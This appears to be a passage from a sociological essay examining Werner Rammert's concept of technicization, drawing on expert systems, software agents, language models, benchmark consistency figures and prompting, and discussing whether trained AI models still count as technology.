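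The constellations raise a problem for the whole scheme. In 1999 Rammert writes that bodies, matter and signs are "all together required to constitute technology", because technology needs use, a dependable causal connection and an archive. He says that a machine nobody operates is a museum exhibit or scrap. But if every technology needs all three media, it is unclear why he assigns a drill to the body and an adding machine to physical things.

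The requirement that all three media be present is too strong. In Rammert's nutcracking example, a tool can preserve the technique as well as a formula can, so it can apparently take the place of a sign. A child who learns a swimming stroke by copying a parent needs neither a tool nor a formula. By 2006 Rammert says only that the three media usually appear together, which is easier to defend.

The sum suggests how to identify the carrier when bodies, things and signs appear together. Both the abacus and the adding machine involve fingers, beads or wheels, and numerals. But if an untrained person uses the abacus, nobody carries the one, whereas anyone who can read digits and turn a wheel will get 85 on the adding machine. The carrier of a schema is the part in which people have fixed it, and which they would have to train, build or write again if they lost it. The other media are needed to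 use the schema. A constellation can contain many schemata with different carriers, as the chip factory does.

Schulz-Schaeffer makes a related criticism of the word "medium". A technical thing is a form that people have given to physical material, but it is also a medium in which they form new ways of acting. Machines are a less neutral medium than sand. The shape of sand grains doesn't affect whether a foot or a hand leaves a print in them, but an office that buys adding machines will arrange its clerks' work around what the machines can do. Schulz-Schaeffer acknowledges that Rammert saw technical things as both form and medium, but thinks Rammert paid too little attention in his earlier writings to how a device's form shapes the practices around it.

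His own theory treats any technology in use as a duality of resources and routines. The resource is a dependable connection of events, which experts usually set up and maintain. The routines are other people's habits of using it. His example is a doctor's instruction to take a medicine three times a day after meals. The patient does not need to know what the drug does in the body, because the experts know. The instruction is clear only because people in this culture usually eat three meals a day at fairly regular intervals. The manufacturer has allowed for that by putting a third of the daily dose in each tablet.

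The treatment requires a thing, a sign and a bodily habit to fit together, much as Rammert says. But nobody trained people to eat three times a day so that they could take tablets. The treatment depends on this habit but did not technicize it, so a technology can need human bodies even when they do not carry its schema.

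## Whether software and AI count as technology

When a firm moves its payroll program from an old computer to a new one, all the hardware changes, but the staff still get the right wages, worked out by the same rules for tax and overtime. The artifact-based view counts the program only as part of a computer, as a pattern of charges in its memory. This is a reasonable position, since a program can't work out wages without a machine to run it, but it makes it hard to say what the two computers have in common. A defender could call them two artifacts of the same type, but they are the same type only because they hold the same instructions.

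For Rammert, a program is itself technology, because programmers have put a schema into signs. But Rammert (2002), in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, is wary of the view, then gaining ground, that technology is nothing but a schema or algorithm. A design must also work in practice, and a payroll program that looks perfect on paper may pay everybody twice. Both sides accept that the program needs a working computer, but they disagree about which part to call the technology. Rammert chooses the part that programmers write, correct and copy.

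### Four expert systems

In the 1990s Rammert and his colleagues studied attempts to turn human expertise into software called expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and draw conclusions from them. The sociologists observed and took part in four projects, at two large industrial companies, an insurance group and a heart transplant clinic. The developers assumed that they could collect all the knowledge in a field, write it down as rules and have a program reason with it. The plan was for the organizations to own this knowledge permanently, weaken their experts' bargaining position and eventually replace the experts.

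Rammert's team found that the need for explicit rules influenced AI systems much more than AI's scientific ideals did, though most people who debated AI at the time assumed that those ideals determined what developers built. Developers appealed to one or another paradigm of AI to justify their methods, and drew motivation from it, but little of it survived in the finished systems. When the heart surgeons put something ambiguously, often for good reasons based on experience, the computer scientists kept pressing until they settled on one version, because a program could not use anything else.

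The clinic's program was meant to decide the order in which patients had surgery. Until then, the staff had kept a card for each patient in a box and moved the cards as circumstances changed. Patients could not see how this worked, but the staff followed unspoken rules of fairness and negotiated individual cases. To use the program, they had to specify in advance how much age, medical signs and a patient's way of life should count. They also had to specify whether members of the Bundestag could move up the list, and nobody would have accepted a written rule that moved them up five places. The program failed as the clinic's system, although the surgeon who had helped develop it kept using it to check his own decisions for gaps and mistakes.

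The other results were mixed. A system for configuring 700 car parts failed as an adviser, and the staff used it instead to print results and invoices. Employees at a company where they had a strong say in management got a system for maintenance work rejected. The insurance group's managers had enough power to push their system through, and the system successfully rationalized the work.

These programs easily fit Rammert's definition, because somebody had written every rule and the computer applied each one the same way every time. The clinic's program failed because it was so fixed, while the work around it depended on people's freedom to make exceptions. Its failure is an extreme example of the drawbacks of algorithmization, but no reason to doubt that software is technology.

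### Programs with room to act

Software agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, are a less straightforward case. An agent may search databases, book the cheapest trip and pay the bill, acting within its instructions but without anyone having specified each step. Rammert insists that such programs are still algorithms. But because programmers nest them inside one another and link them more loosely, they can respond to a situation in several ways. He thinks a system of a thousand agents that pass tasks around and avoid partners that have proved unreliable looks more like a negotiation than a chain of gears.

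Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer divide action into three levels, which they take from the sociologist Anthony Giddens and use against his intentions. At the lowest level, acting means only making a difference. A bank clerk and a cash machine both do this when they count out money. The middle level requires the ability to act differently. The clerk can adapt if a customer suddenly asks for less money in smaller notes, while a simple machine carries on with its program. More advanced machines can adjust to such changes, and so come closer to the clerk.

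The highest level involves intentions and the ability to explain what one has done. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point to agents whose programmers use "belief", "desire" and "intention" as working parts of the code, though they do not credit machines with consciousness. These agents keep a commitment until they fulfil it or it lapses. Here the language of intentions describes how the algorithm works, and is more than a convenient way for onlookers to talk about it.

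Rammert's definition leaves unclear whether technicization requires the individual steps to be fixed or only their effect. He says that the people and devices involved in flying an aircraft have varying degrees of agency on the one hand and of technicization on the other, which suggests that a device with more freedom is less technicized. But Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also distinguish purely mechanical systems, in which the engineer fixes both the movements and their effect, from self-regulating systems, in which the engineer fixes the effect and leaves the steps open. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at twenty degrees by switching the heating on at different times every day. Similarly, a delivery robot that can steer around a chair is more dependable than one that cannot. Freedom in the steps can therefore make the effect more reliable.

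Writing about machine learning in 2019, Rammert said that people had until then counted machines and automatic systems as technology only if they could design, use and control them safely and unambiguously for a particular purpose. He argued that as systems gain freedom through choice, inference and learning, they gradually become more like social institutions, which nobody can strictly determine or control either. He warned that people might gradually lose the power to set goals and intervene, as systems changed their own rules for reasons their users could not follow, but he dismissed the idea of a conscious takeover as science fiction. He still called these systems technical and named no point at which one would stop being technology.

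### A schema that nobody wrote

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains a huge set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of a text. To answer a question, the computer combines these numbers with the user's words through many multiplications and additions, which give a probability for every possible next fragment. The computer picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

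Each arithmetic step inside a language model is as exact as a step in a program that adds in columns. Anyone who can read code can find the line in the adding program that carries the one. A language model also outputs 85 for 47 + 38, but no programmer wrote a carrying rule into it. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* describes machines that learn to perform tasks in ways their programmers did not intend and sometimes cannot understand. The model's internal arithmetic therefore follows a fixed schema, but nobody has written one for the tasks that people give it.

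Rammert's former co-author Schulz-Schaeffer (2026) makes this contrast central in *Wie sich erlernte von designter Technik unterscheidet*. He describes familiar technical artifacts as ready-made solutions to problems that somebody has defined in advance. This is obvious for a document scanner, but he thinks it also holds for an electric motor, despite its many uses. A language model learns its main abilities from patterns in its training data, and these abilities are not tied to any task before further training. He concludes that language models are not tools, but he still counts them as "unscripted" technology.

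Other German-speaking sociologists also still call AI "technology" but qualify the term with a new adjective. Dickel (2025), in *Was war KI?*, reviews the work of Roger Häußling and Schmitt, who call deep learning "transclassical" technology. They argue that its control structures emerge from probabilities and connections, and that it is sensitive to context in a way that classical technology is not. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, puts more emphasis on continuity. He places present-day AI in the long joint development of technology and society, and discusses it in terms of distributed agency and levels of action, much as Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer did in 2002. These works do not settle whether a trained model meets Rammert's own definition.

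### Exact steps, uncertain answers

A computer runs a trained model by an algorithm, and Rammert rightly remarks that software agents are still algorithms. This establishes only that the model's arithmetic is technology, but people use language models for the text they produce. Whether a machine is reliable depends on which effect we have in mind. A lottery machine, which works by ordinary mechanics, reliably produces a draw that nobody can predict. A language model almost never fails to produce fluent text, but producing a correct answer is a different effect, which exact arithmetic does not guarantee.

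Rammert's account of human bodies offers a better defence. He never required a schema to be written down, and a cyclist's trained movements still count as technicization. Training a model is in some ways more like drilling a recruit than writing a program, because it relies on repetition and correction. If so, the lack of a written rule doesn't exclude the model. Its schema would be in signs, as with other software, but people would have instilled it through something like practice.

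The comparison is weaker for the first stage of training. A drill sergeant has a movement in mind before the recruits start to practise, whereas the first stage of training a language model, according to Schulz-Schaeffer, aims to find whatever patterns the data contain. Only the later stage resembles a drill with a known result. In that stage, developers use labelled examples and people's ratings to adjust the model for particular tasks.

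### How reliable is a model?

Since Rammert treats technicization as a matter of degree, we could call a trained model technology to the extent that its effects are dependable. He set no numerical threshold, and using test scores to apply his criterion goes beyond his theory. But some recent figures suit this purpose unusually well because they measure repetition.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models a test of 544 questions, many with pictures, that people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers recorded how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently over repeated tries and related questions.

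The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistency, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

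The consistency score is more relevant for Rammert's purposes because his definition depends on whether an effect recurs. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four tries in a row right about 89% of the time. Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% therefore comes from small error rates adding up. These errors are still a serious problem for anyone building something out of many such steps, just as an adding machine that carried the one correctly 97% of the time would be useless for long sums.

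The figures don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. They also note that models now reach gold-medal level at the world finals of competitive programming but still fail at tasks that seem trivial. So a model can be very capable overall yet not very technicized at a given task. A single degree of technicization for the whole model would be misleading, and the theory works better when applied to one task at a time.

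An awkward consequence of this approach is that next year's models would count as more technicized if they scored 99.9% for consistency, even if their developers understood them no better. The definition would then depend on reliability alone and no longer require a fixed schema. Rammert could reply that an effect that returns so regularly must come from some schema, whether or not anyone can read it. That seems reasonable for a cyclist, whose skill we can at least watch and correct, but it is less reassuring for a model, because people who don't know the schema can't tell in advance which variation of the task will make it fail.

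### Fixing a model from outside

People also make models more dependable by restricting how they are used. Schulz-Schaeffer describes both the later stage of training and the writing of prompts (users' instructions to the model) as forms of scripting. A prompt narrows down what the model is likely to say. In one of his examples, a user asks ChatGPT to explain the word "or". It explains that you can have an apple or a banana but not both when the prompt casts it as a primary-school teacher, and that "or" allows both when the prompt casts it as a professor of logic.

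Some researchers describe prompting as programming in ordinary language. Schulz-Schaeffer thinks this is misleading, because a command to a machine triggers a ready-made response, while a prompt is one more input that the model matches to patterns. A user has to consider how the model will "understand" the instruction, as with a human colleague. Many prompting techniques, such as giving examples or asking for an answer step by step, come from the way people explain tasks to each other.

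He is right that a prompt is not a command, but people can combine prompts with commands. An office might use a model to sort incoming letters. The staff write one prompt and don't change it. An ordinary program accepts only the answers "invoice", "complaint" and "other", and sends anything else to a clerk. The office has picked out one effect, fixed the procedure and closed it off, which is what Rammert calls technicization. The model may still put a complaint in the wrong pile, so the result is less dependable than a payroll program. The model on its own has no schema for sorting letters, but the system as a whole is technicized to a considerable degree. In Rammert's vocabulary, the model looks like a medium and the sorting procedure like its form.

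### Halfmann's objection

Halfmann would place the limit elsewhere. He argued in 2003 that if society really addressed a technology as an actor, it would no longer be technology but some kind of individual. He added that no such case could be observed at the time. His reason comes from Luhmann, for whom technology takes the place of agreement and disagreement. People can use a light switch, for example, without having to persuade it. If they did have to persuade a device, it would no longer spare them that effort, and they would be dealing with it as they deal with each other.

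More than twenty years later, people ask chatbots for advice and argue with them, but conversation alone does not make a program an actor. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by reusing a word from the user's answer in its next question. His secretary began to use it in earnest. ELIZA followed about as fixed a schema as any program could, and it would be odd to say that it stopped being technology whenever she used it. Halfmann could fairly reply that he meant something more established in society than one person's behaviour.

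On that stricter reading, Schulz-Schaeffer gives some reason to think that language models have not crossed the line. He compares prompting with the kinds of action that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished, and finds that it fits none of them. Prompting resembles strategic action, because users try to influence the model in their own interest, but rewards and threats don't work on the model as they would on a rational opponent. It also partly resembles communication, because a good prompt describes a situation in terms that match what the model has learned. But he thinks it makes no sense to say that the user and the model coordinate their plans based on a shared view of the situation.

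Rammert can also question whether anything has to be either technology or an actor. Everybody addresses his sharpshooter as an actor, yet the sharpshooter's trained movement of aiming and firing is technicized. Both could also be true of a thing. If a court one day held a program itself liable for a broken contract, the program would be Halfmann's new kind of individual, but an engineer could still ask which of its operations gave the same result every time.
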